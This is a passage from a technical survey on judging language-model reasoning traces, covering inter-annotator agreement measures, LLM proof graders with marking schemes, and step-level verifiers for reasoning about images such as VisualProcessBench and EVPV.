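The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two judges give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common, because two judges who nearly always write "correct" will usually agree, whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from judges who assign labels at random but at their usual rates, then

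$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an extreme example, the three domain experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of their annotations of reasoning traces, but their kappa was only 0.067. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 92% by chance. Rare labels make chance agreement high, so the low kappa does not necessarily mean the experts did badly. A variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% gives 0.853 for the same annotations.

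For marks on a scale, a near miss should count for less than a large difference. Quadratic weighted kappa does this. With $K$ possible marks, let $O_{ij}$ be the share of traces that get mark $i$ from one judge and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ the share expected by chance. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Quadratically weighted kappa counts a gap of two marks four times as much as a gap of one. It can be low even when the judges mostly agree, if most traces get the same mark. Gwet's AC2 reduces this problem by pooling both judges' marks to estimate chance agreement.

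Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between two judges' marks, in points. Rank correlation, such as Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$, measures how similarly the judges order the traces. Before LLM judges became common, researchers tested trace metrics such as ROSCOE (2022) mainly by rank correlation with human ratings.

A grader can rank solutions much as human judges do and still have a larger mean absolute error (MAE) than a grader that gives every solution the same mark. Suppose experts give three proofs 1, 3 and 5 points, and a model gives them 3, 5 and 7. The rank correlation is perfect, but the MAE is 2. A grader that gives every proof 4 points has a lower MAE, 1.7, but its marks don't show which proof is best. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads.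 Its marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human marks, but its MAE was 2.32 points. Giving every solution the average human mark would have given an MAE of about 1.87.

Agreement figures for steps and for whole traces are even harder to compare, because the same disagreement can produce different figures depending on what is counted. Suppose two annotators read a ten-step trace, and one marks only step 3 wrong while the other marks only step 4. Their agreement is 100% on whether the trace contains an error, 80% on the step labels, and 0% on which step is the first error. If both also count every step after the first error as wrong, their agreement on the step labels rises to 90%.

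### How far people agree with one another

The fairest comparison comes from a small pilot in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). Six annotators independently read the same 18 model-written solutions to hard physics questions. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

| Question | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9 |
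| Which step is the first error, within one step? | 64.3 |
| Which step is the first error, exactly? | 43.4 |

Annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. They had to decide whether the abandoned approach counted as an error. The exact-step figure is close to the 46% for the first three annotators in *ProcessBench*, who worked on mathematics solutions.

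Agreement is lower on which step is wrong than on whether a trace contains an error, partly because there are more steps to choose from than verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels on 174 traces with labels from a debate between two language models. In 79.3% of traces, the two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error. Where both named a step, they matched 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% for steps picked at random. The final labels put an error in 107 of the study's 237 traces. If both sides flagged traces at that rate, they would agree by chance on whether there was an error about 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the results are about 0.58 for whether there was an error and 0.43 for the exact step, a smaller difference than in the raw percentages.

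*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found lower agreement at the step level. Across 664 rubric items from 100 traces, a language model and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the trace satisfied the item, but only 80.7% of the time on which step was responsible.

People can agree well on individual steps when the question is narrow. For *GRACE* (2026), annotators judged whether each step was faithful to a supplied text and reached a kappa of 0.82, even though the test set was chosen to favour traces on which LLM judges disagreed. Their kappa for the type of error was 0.75. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports over 95% agreement on the positions of wrong steps in reasoning about audio. That figure covers only traces on which two language models had agreed, so it probably overstates agreement on harder ones.

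Agreement on whole traces also depends on what the judges are asked. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two annotators decided whether a model had mainly tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. Their kappa was 0.96, but this is a much easier question than whether a proof is sound. In *MiraMind* (2025), two people judged mental-health reasoning on four criteria and agreed 83% to 92% of the time. More cases were borderline when they judged whether each part of the reasoning was necessary.

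*MiraMind* also shows that the choice of agreement measure can change the result. An LLM judge matched the human consensus more often on whether terminology was concise (74.3%) than on whether each step was necessary (68.6%), but kappa was lower for terminology (0.426) than for steps (0.479).

### ProofBench and the marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of whole-trace marks. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads graded the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

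This looks similar to the 90.4% agreement on pass or fail in the Open Proof Corpus, but the one-point margin is generous. Two people picking marks from 0 to 7 at random would be within one point of each other 34% of the time.

For each problem, the experts graded with a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from reference solutions. They judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. They used the schemes as guides rather than checklists, so a valid alternative proof could earn full marks. One scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two polynomials share a zero coefficient, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving a final lemma, so a proof with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5 of the 7 points.

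A marking scheme falls between step-level and whole-trace scoring. Each checkpoint can cover several sentences, and the sentences between checkpoints may not affect the mark. For the pens problem, a scheme might give 2 points for finding 4 packs, 2 for the price before the discount, 2 for the discount and 1 for the final price. The pens trace would earn all 7 points because step 4 gives the right discount, or 6 if the grader deducts a point for the slip in step 3. A verifier that requires every step to be correct would fail the trace because of that slip.

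Six models acted as graders, with access to a reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows their mean absolute error (MAE) against the experts' marks.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
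| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced every model's error, and by more than the reference solution did. Only o3 did better with both the scheme and the solution than with the scheme alone. The instructions mattered less. Telling o4-mini and Gemini to follow the scheme strictly lowered their MAE but also lowered their rank correlation, while o3 did better on both measures with flexible instructions.

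Some of the benefit comes from the experts having graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks moved further from the experts'. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well a model applies a standard that people have also used than of how well it judges a proof on its own.

*RefGrader* avoids this problem because the model writes its own marking scheme. Its workflow has five steps:

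1. Group the available reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the solution being graded.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas.
4. Divide 7 points among those ideas.
5. Look for errors and grade the solution against the scheme.

The researchers tested the workflow on solutions from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades for model-written solutions, and on 90 solutions to IMO Shortlist problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout.

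| Method | MathArena MAE | IMO Shortlist MAE |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Marking scheme, basic version | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Marking scheme, best version | 1.26 | 1.19 |

On MathArena, the reference solution alone barely helped, while the marking scheme removed about a third of the error. The best marking scheme there gives points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference, and the best one on the Shortlist gives more points for ideas that are harder to find. Averaging repeated grades from the same method usually had no consistent benefit, so the extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain.

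### One pass against staged grading

Ma and colleagues also tested whether grading in stages helps. In their two-stage version, the grader first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors, then uses that output to choose a mark.

| Grader | MAE, one pass | MAE, two stages | Kendall's $\tau$, one pass | Kendall's $\tau$, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.065 | 0.502 | 0.444 |
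| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.245 | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.299 | 0.429 | 0.371 |

Grading in two stages helped o4-mini but hurt o3, the stronger grader. This resembles the earlier finding that checking each step separately helps weaker verifiers most. Here, however, the grader reads the whole proof in both stages, so the experiment divides the grading task but not the trace.

The effects, about 0.1 points, are also small enough to fall within the 95% confidence intervals of the one-pass results (±0.12 for o3 and ±0.19 for o4-mini). A three-stage version, in which the grader criticises its first evaluation before giving a final mark, reversed the pattern. The criticism stage lowered o3's error from 1.107 to 1.055 and raised o4-mini's from 1.400 to 1.433, and the final stage changed little.

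Repeating the one-pass evaluation worked better. The final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which is given the reference solution and marking scheme each time. Its MAE is 0.926, and 77.7% of its marks are within a point of the experts', about ten percentage points below the experts' rate with one another. Using the mean instead of the median raised Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.540 to 0.578 but put only 69.7% of marks within a point, probably because fractional averages often fall just outside the margin.

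### Marks out of seven against pass or fail

A finer score helps distinguish between proofs that would all pass or all fail. To test this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader selected averaged 4.14 points, while those selected by a simple pass-or-fail evaluator averaged 2.48. Always choosing the proof the experts scored highest would have averaged 4.62.

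Both evaluators read the complete proof, so this comparison concerns score resolution rather than the size of the unit being scored. If a pass-or-fail evaluator rejects all 16 proofs, its scores can't be used to pick the one that made the most progress. ProofGrader also combines five runs and uses a marking scheme, so its finer scale may not account for the entire difference.

When the decision is only pass or fail, cheap models can agree with human graders about as well as expensive ones. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested five models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of expert-graded olympiad proofs. The models were given a reference solution but not the problem's marking scheme. A mark of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass.

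| Judge | Pass/fail agreement (%) | Kappa | Spearman's $\rho$ | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0 | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5 | 0 | – | $0 |

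The last row shows that kappa is needed because a judge that fails every proof without reading it agrees with the experts 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's lead is not meaningful, since it averaged 85.1% over four runs. But it and DeepSeek were no worse than the two expensive models within a margin of five points. Claude and Gemini ranked the proofs better in this sample, but that advantage may be due to the sample's small size, since the cheap judges' rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark.

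Grayzel repeated the test of the three cheap judges on ProofBench. Their kappas ranged from 0.609 to 0.730, much as before, but their ranking changed: Gemma went from worst to best, while DeepSeek, which had been best on the full IMO-GradingBench, was now worst. The results support using cheap judges for this task, but they don't support choosing any particular one.

Some apparent disagreement comes from the scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to score a proof that deserved 4 or 5 as either a 1 or a 6, and a 6 counts as a pass. When all three cheap judges had to agree before a proof passed, they passed 45 of the 1,000 proofs that the experts had failed. The experts had given 32 of those 45 a 4 or 5.

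### When strict checking departs from human grades

Step-level checking can also disagree with human grades because it counts one mistake several times. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. If a ten-step proof has a mistake at step 3 and every later step depends on it, this rule marks eight steps wrong. A grader with a marking scheme might deduct only one or two points out of seven if the mistake is minor. Human experts applied both standards, so the disagreement here comes from different grading instructions rather than from differences between human and model judgment.

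*AdvancedMathBench* instructed its annotators to continue past minor defects and inspect the whole argument up to the first fatal error, which is closer to ordinary grading.

Models sometimes grade more harshly than people, even with a human rubric. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants with a grading system built on o3-mini, using 30 student submissions to one proof question with five dependent parts. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric category for solution quality 86.67% of the time. The model's choice matched the graduates' 67.33% of the time and the undergraduates' 62.67% of the time.

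When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. The model's grades often differed from theirs because it penalised a real mistake more heavily. It also treated skipped steps as gaps where the course accepted them, and sometimes lowered the grade because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other 93.33% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only 33.33% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that later parts are harder because a grader must decide how far to forgive earlier errors. The study covers one question, one course and an old model, and the model graded whole parts instead of single steps.

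Requiring unanimous approval makes a verifier stricter still. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review each answer eight times and rejected the answer if any review found a substantive error. Compared with mathematicians' judgements of 600 answers, this rule had a false-rejection rate of 18.1% and a false-acceptance rate of 8.7%. The mathematicians accepted 68.4% of the answers that only one review had flagged. If the reviews erred independently, each would need to wrongly flag only 2.5% of sound answers to produce that false-rejection rate.

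*RefGrader*, however, provides evidence that a step-by-step instruction doesn't necessarily make a grader strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to analyse the proof step by step and find every error. In a single pass, it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it was too generous to weak proofs and almost never gave fewer than 3 points.

The same model can show both tendencies. Without a reference or marking scheme, o3 overmarked ProofBench's weakest proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) by an average of 1.7 points. It gave the best proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with the added context. It may therefore have trouble judging how much progress a proof has made, which would compress its marks towards the middle. Ma and colleagues found both kinds of error in 50 proofs where ProofGrader's marks differed from the experts'. ProofGrader sometimes rewarded sophisticated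 methods built on false claims, and at other times counted one flaw twice or required needless detail.

Agreement among several models does not solve this problem, because they can share the same tendencies. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that frontier models grading with a full rubric agreed considerably more with one another, typically with correlations above 0.7, than with the human reference.

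### Overall structure against individual steps

People may also care about how a trace is organised, which neither a first-error label nor a correctness mark captures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, compare both whole traces and individual steps. They check whether the whole trace keeps to the problem and avoids needless branches and rechecks, and whether individual steps are valid and free of repetition.

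To compare two traces, the researchers draw each as a graph of dependent steps. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, assesses the overall structure from a short summary of each part of the graph, and the individual steps from the text of the main path to the answer. The judge then combines these assessments into a preference for one trace. The researchers repeat each comparison with the traces in both orders and keep only consistent preferences. They use only traces with correct answers, so the preferences concern the quality of the reasoning.

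A reward model trained on 103,000 of these preferences gives one score to the whole trace. On about 1,500 held-out pairs, it picked the preferred trace 88.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the PRM ReasonFlux-PRM-7B and 46.3%, slightly below chance, for the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

The comparison favours the whole-trace model, which was trained on the same kind of preferences used in the test. The PRMs were trained mainly to recognise correct or useful steps, so their scores may not separate two correct traces when one simply digresses more. An ordinary LLM judge given the unstructured traces agreed with 93% of the preferences when it chose a winner, but it declared 232 ties. The graph may therefore help mainly with close cases.

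Three human experts checked the preferences on 400 pairs and agreed with 90.0% of them, excluding ties. If the models' errors were independent of the errors in the preferences, the whole-trace model would agree with the experts about 81% of the time, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B about 60% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B about 47%. These are rough estimates because the experts did not assess the reward models directly. The published check gives only one agreement figure, for the overall preference, so it can't show whether the experts agreed more with the judgements of structure or of individual steps.

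## What changes when the model reasons about images?

A model that answers a question about an image can misread the image, an error that can't occur when a model works only from text. It can also read the image correctly and then reason badly, as in any text problem. A verifier has to read the image too, so it may repeat the model's misreading or reject a correct description because its own reading is wrong.

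### One misread bar

Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 pens in March and 60 in April, and the question asks by what percentage sales rose. The right answer is 50%. A model writes:

1. The March bar stands at 40.
2. The April bar stands at 70.
3. Sales rose by 70 − 40 = 30 pens.
4. 30 is 75% of 40, so sales rose by 75%.

Step 2 is a misreading. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from it, but the answer is wrong. Another trace might read both bars correctly and find a rise of 20 pens, but then make a bad inference in step 4 by dividing by 60 instead of 40, which gives 33%.

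| Evaluation | Misread bar (75%) | Wrong division (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | wrong | wrong |
| Whole-chain verdict, with the image | incorrect | incorrect |
| Step validity, with the image | only step 2 wrong | only step 4 wrong |
| Step validity, without the image | no error found | only step 4 wrong |

Whole-chain evaluation gives both traces the same verdict, which is enough to reject them. Step-level evaluation also shows what to fix, since one model needs to reread the chart and the other needs to redo a division. But a step-level verifier that can't see the chart, or can't read it well, passes every step of the first trace. In text, a later contradiction often exposes an earlier mistake. Here, nothing in steps 3 and 4 contradicts the reading of 70, so the verifier has to check the chart to find the mistake.

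The labels for steps 3 and 4 also depend on the criterion. Both steps are valid given the earlier ones, but "sales rose by 30 pens" is false as a claim about the chart. Rollout labeling would probably mark steps 2 to 4 as bad, because most continuations would keep using the 70 unless the model looked at the chart again.

*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. OpenAI's o1 had to find the perimeter of a parallelogram, and in one solution it mistook a 12-metre side for the height. It then correctly used the sine of 60° to calculate a side of 13.9 metres, and gave a perimeter of 47.7 metres instead of 44. URSA, a PRM trained on over a million examples of mathematical reasoning about images, gave this solution a higher average score (0.89) than a correct one (0.72).

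### VisualProcessBench

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, the most widely used test of step-level evaluation for images. It contains 2,866 solutions with 26,950 human step labels, an average of 9.4 per solution. The questions come from five benchmarks, four of them mathematical, and the solutions come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B-Preview and InternVL2.5-78B. Annotators marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 wrong and 2,674 neutral, which means the step contains no reasoning or adds no information.

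The labels cost about 5 cents per step, or roughly 1,440 dollars in total. Thirteen people with at least a university degree finished the work in three days, at about 37 dollars per person per day. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 42 seconds on each step, compared with 16 minutes for the Olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They saw the correct answer and could skip questions they didn't understand. The researchers reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent back batches with mistakes.

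*ProcessBench* tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a solution, while VisualProcessBench tests whether it can find every error. The researchers made this choice because newer models often correct their own mistakes, and a test that stops at the first error ignores what follows. Labeling every error also suits images because, if a solution misreads a bar in a chart and then divides by the wrong number, a first-error label records only the misreading.

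The disadvantage is that annotators must decide how to label steps that build on a mistake, and in the published examples they do so inconsistently. In one solution, the model misreads where a curve crosses the axis and then compares the misread value with others, and the annotators marked both steps wrong. In another, the model chooses the wrong two numbers to add, 54 and 32, but the annotators marked "54 + 32 = 86" correct. A third example looks like a labelling mistake. The solution subtracts the lowest figure in a sales table, 81, from the highest, 97, to get a range of 16, yet the annotators marked every step of the calculation wrong.

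The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps:

$$\text{Macro-F1} = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}}+F_1^{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the steps given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the steps that should have the label, the share that get it). The calculation leaves out neutral steps. A verifier that marks every step correct gets an F1 of about 81 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones, which averages to 41, while random guessing that matches the true proportions of correct and wrong steps scores 50. InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, scored 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on wrong ones when the researchers prompted it as a judge. Its average of 48.0 is no better than guessing because it is too lenient, as weak judges also are on text.

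### Matching a trace against reference steps

Researchers can compare every model's trace with one correct solution per question instead of asking people to label each model's steps. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) does this with VRC-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 questions in eight categories, including charts, medical images and science. GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions, and human verifiers checked them and corrected over 25% of the data. The final solutions contain 4,173 steps.

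GPT-4o also scores the traces. It compares each trace with the reference on ten attributes, such as faithfulness to the reference, missing steps and invented steps. The average is called the "step score", but it rates the whole chain and can't show which step misread the image. A serious error may also barely lower the score. If a trace lost half the marks on two attributes because of the misread bar and none on the other eight, it would still score 90%.

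The step scores only loosely follow the accuracy of the answers. GPT-4o has the highest step score, 76.7, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a step score of 72.1, answered more questions correctly (61.4% against 59.3%). GPT-4o mini also beat Claude on steps, with 74.1, although its accuracy was five points lower than Claude's. GPT-4o wrote the first draft of every reference solution and graded the traces, so the metric may favour models that write like GPT-4o.

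Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, combine three kinds of score for 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference steps, about four per question, and people spent roughly 120 hours checking and revising them. That is about five minutes per question, or 77 seconds per step. The evaluation of a trace then has three parts:

1. Check the final answer.
2. Split the trace into steps and match them with the reference steps. Precision is the share of the trace's steps that are correct and relevant, and recall is the share of the reference steps that the trace covers.
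3. Mark the trace against a rubric, whose items each belong to knowledge, perception or reasoning. One item might ask whether the model read the title of a chart correctly.

For the misread bar, the trace would fail the answer check, "April is 60" would have no counterpart in the matching, and a rubric could classify the failure as one of perception. Together, these checks can show why the trace failed as well as that it failed. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, and the quality rules for the human work were loose, since Huang and colleagues discarded an annotator's work only if more than 30% of a sample failed inspection.

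The judge, Qwen3-32B, takes only text as input. It can detect a misreading of the image that conflicts with the reference, but it can't verify a trace's description of anything in the image that the reference leaves out. On 300 instances that people also judged, the answer accuracies from the judge and from people differed by less than one percentage point, and the differences at the finer levels were also small.

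Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking had the best answer accuracy on images, 70.6%, with a step recall of 58.3% and a precision of only 23.4%. True steps that the short reference doesn't need also lower precision, so this figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's steps are false. GPT-5 reached a precision of 39.6%, but the two figures are hardly comparable because GPT-5's private reasoning is hidden, and Huang and colleagues scored the tidier explanation in its response instead.

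Both benchmarks can also underrate a trace that solves the problem differently from the reference. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which matches intermediate results with simple rules and may give a valid alternative derivation only partial credit. An LLM judge can be more flexible than a rule, but it still compares the trace with only one solution.

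### Do misreadings matter less than bad reasoning?

Huang and colleagues defined a hallucination as a claim that conflicts with the image, known facts or the logic of the argument. They found hallucinations in fewer than 15% of traces with right answers and more than 30% of those with wrong answers. In GLM-4.1V-Thinking, the model they analysed most closely, about half of the hallucinations were perception errors. Across models, however, traces with only perception errors were less strongly linked to wrong answers than traces with reasoning errors. The researchers conclude that perception errors are more common but less harmful.

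The misread bar suggests a different explanation. The later results based on it, 30 pens and 75%, also differ from the reference, so a judge could easily mark them as reasoning errors. The trace would then count as having both kinds of error, and such mixed traces were more common than those with only one kind. The perception-only group would be left with misreadings that the rest of the solution didn't use, which would explain why they seldom change the answer. To settle the question, someone would have to correct only the misreading and let the model continue.

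In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test by giving a model an accurate written description of each image along with the image itself. The model's answers became substantially more accurate. They also report that misreadings are the largest cause of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench. Poor perception seems to cause many wrong answers, at least on mathematical diagrams.

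### Selecting answers with VisualPRM

Wang, Gao and colleagues also trained VisualPRM, a PRM with 8 billion parameters, on about 400,000 solutions with 2 million rollout labels. One success in 16 continuations was enough for a "correct" label. This is very lenient on multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. Only about 10% of the training steps got a "wrong" label, compared with 29% of the steps in VisualProcessBench. Even so, requiring a quarter of the continuations to succeed lowered the PRM's VisualProcessBench score from 62.0 to 60.2 and its selection accuracy by about a point.

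For comparison, the researchers trained an ORM on nearly the same data, but merged each solution's steps into one step with a single label. The table shows each method's average accuracy over seven benchmarks when choosing from N solutions.

| Generator | N | Majority vote (%) | ORM (%) | VisualPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
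| InternVL2.5-8B | 128 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 8 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 32 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 128 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.4 |

With a single solution per question, the generators scored 32.8% and 29.5%. The PRM had the best average in every row. Its lead over the ORM grew from 1.5 to 4.3 points with InternVL2.5-8B, where the ORM stopped improving. With MiniCPM-V2.6, the lead was 1.7 points at N = 8, 2.9 at N = 32 and 2.2 at N = 128, so a larger N doesn't always widen the PRM's lead.

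The pattern in the averages also has exceptions. On DynaMath, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly, majority voting scored 22.6% and the PRM 19.4% with 128 solutions from InternVL2.5-8B. On the logic benchmark LogicVista, the ORM scored 40.7% and the PRM 38.3% with 128 solutions from MiniCPM-V2.6.

This is still the clearest evidence that step labels help with images, because the ORM and PRM learned from the same solutions. On text questions from 14 subjects, by contrast, step-level and whole-chain classifiers tied. The short solutions may partly explain the difference. They average 5.6 steps in the training data, and the researchers merged steps whenever a solution had more than 12, so false alarms had little chance to accumulate.

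Selecting by the average step score worked best, at 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for the minimum and 35.9% for the maximum. VisualPRM learned from rollout labels, so it should give a low score to every step that relies on a misread value, and those low scores together pull down the mean. On text, averaging looks like a poor rule because a single bad step barely lowers the mean.

Unfamiliar images can make such scores less reliable. Qiao and colleagues' PRM overestimated a weaker solver's chances of success by more on MathVision, which was outside its training data, than on familiar geometry problems.

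### When step scores help a prompted judge

Tu and colleagues tested seven vision-language models as judges, none of them trained as verifiers. GPT-4o wrote up to 16 solutions per question, and the judges scored every step from 1 to 5. The researchers then chose a solution by either its average step score, which they call a PRM, or the score of its last step, which they call an ORM. Both rules use the same step scores, so the experiment compares aggregation rules and doesn't test a verifier trained on whole solutions.

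Using the last step's score did slightly better than averaging the scores of all steps on four benchmarks of mathematics and academic questions, by an average of 0.3 points. Averaging all steps did better by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which contains questions about everyday photographs. Averaging only the last two steps did best on two of the academic benchmarks, beating the last step alone by 0.41 points on MMStar and 0.57 points on MathVista. These differences are too small to recommend one rule for all images.

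A larger difference came from how much a question depends on the picture. MathVerse has versions of its problems that put most of the information in the text and versions that put it in the diagram:

| Selection | Mostly text (%) | Mostly diagram (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's single answer | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Last step's score | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| Average of all step scores | 62.0 | 48.9 |

Both rules helped by about three points when the text presented the problem and hurt by about two when the diagram did. Scoring more steps doesn't help a judge that can't read the diagram well. VisualPRM did better on MathVerse problems that appear only as an image, where it raised InternVL2.5-8B from 22.8% to 35.8% with eight solutions, compared with 30.5% for majority voting. Training the verifier probably helps here, but InternVL2.5-8B also has more room to improve because it starts from a much lower accuracy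 than GPT-4o.

Tu and colleagues then built a benchmark, ViLBench. They ranked questions by how much better the average of all step scores did than the last step's score, and kept 600 near the top. This selection should make step scores win on ViLBench. The average led by 3.0 points on solutions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had also used to choose the questions, but by only 0.3, 0.9 and 0 points on solutions from three other generators. The advantage may therefore have been partly chance. ViLBench is better suited to comparing PRMs with one another than to showing that step scores are necessary.

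### Checking the visual claims first

A low step score on an image problem is ambiguous, because the step may contain bad reasoning or the verifier may have misread the picture. Wang, Guan and colleagues published a method in March 2026 that checks the reading separately. They call it explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), and it has six steps:

1. Prompt the solver to state the visual claim behind each step, or "null" if the step doesn't depend on the image. In the chart example, the claims are "March is 40" and "April is 70".
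2. Have a separate model extract a structured list of facts from the image, such as numbers, which lines are parallel and how the parts of a figure fit together. This happens once per question, and all the candidate solutions share the list.
3. Compare each claim with the list to get a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the support scores for the $M$ claims into one reliability score for the trace:

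$$r = \left[\,\prod_{j=1}^{M}(p_j+\epsilon)\right]^{1/M}$$

5. Have a verifier give each step a base score $R_t^{\text{base}}$ from −1 to 1. Leave the score alone if the step doesn't depend on the image, and otherwise shrink it towards zero when $r$ is low:

$$R_t = \alpha(r)\,R_t^{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r-\tau)}}$$

6. To select among candidates, rescale the step scores to run from 0 to 1 and take their geometric mean.

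The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps a support score of 0 from making the product exactly 0, $\tau$ sets how much reliability is enough, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the scores shrink below that point. Because step 4 uses a geometric mean, one unsupported claim lowers the whole reliability score.

Suppose the extractor reads both bars correctly, so the claim about March gets a support of 1 and the claim about April 0.05. Then $r$ is about 0.22. With illustrative values of $\tau = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$, $\alpha$ is about 0.06. If the verifier failed to detect the misreading and gave the four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the scores of steps 1 and 2 shrink to about 0.05, and the trace's score falls from 0.94 to 0.71. A trace with the right readings keeps nearly all of its score and ranks higher.

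But if the verifier had detected the misreading and scored step 2 at −0.8, the same rule would shrink that penalty too, raising the trace's score from 0.54 to 0.69. EVPV therefore helps when the verifier misses a visual error, but it can weaken a correct penalty when the verifier detects the error.

The reliability score also covers the whole trace, so one bad reading weakens the scores of correct readings, such as step 1 here. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate reliability score for each step. They also note that the solver reports its own visual claims, so it can leave some out.

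### VisualProcessBench results in 2026

Wang, Guan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier, EVPV-PRM, and compared it with other PRMs and prompted judges. The last column shows the judges' results when they also received the extracted facts.

| Verifier | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
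| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
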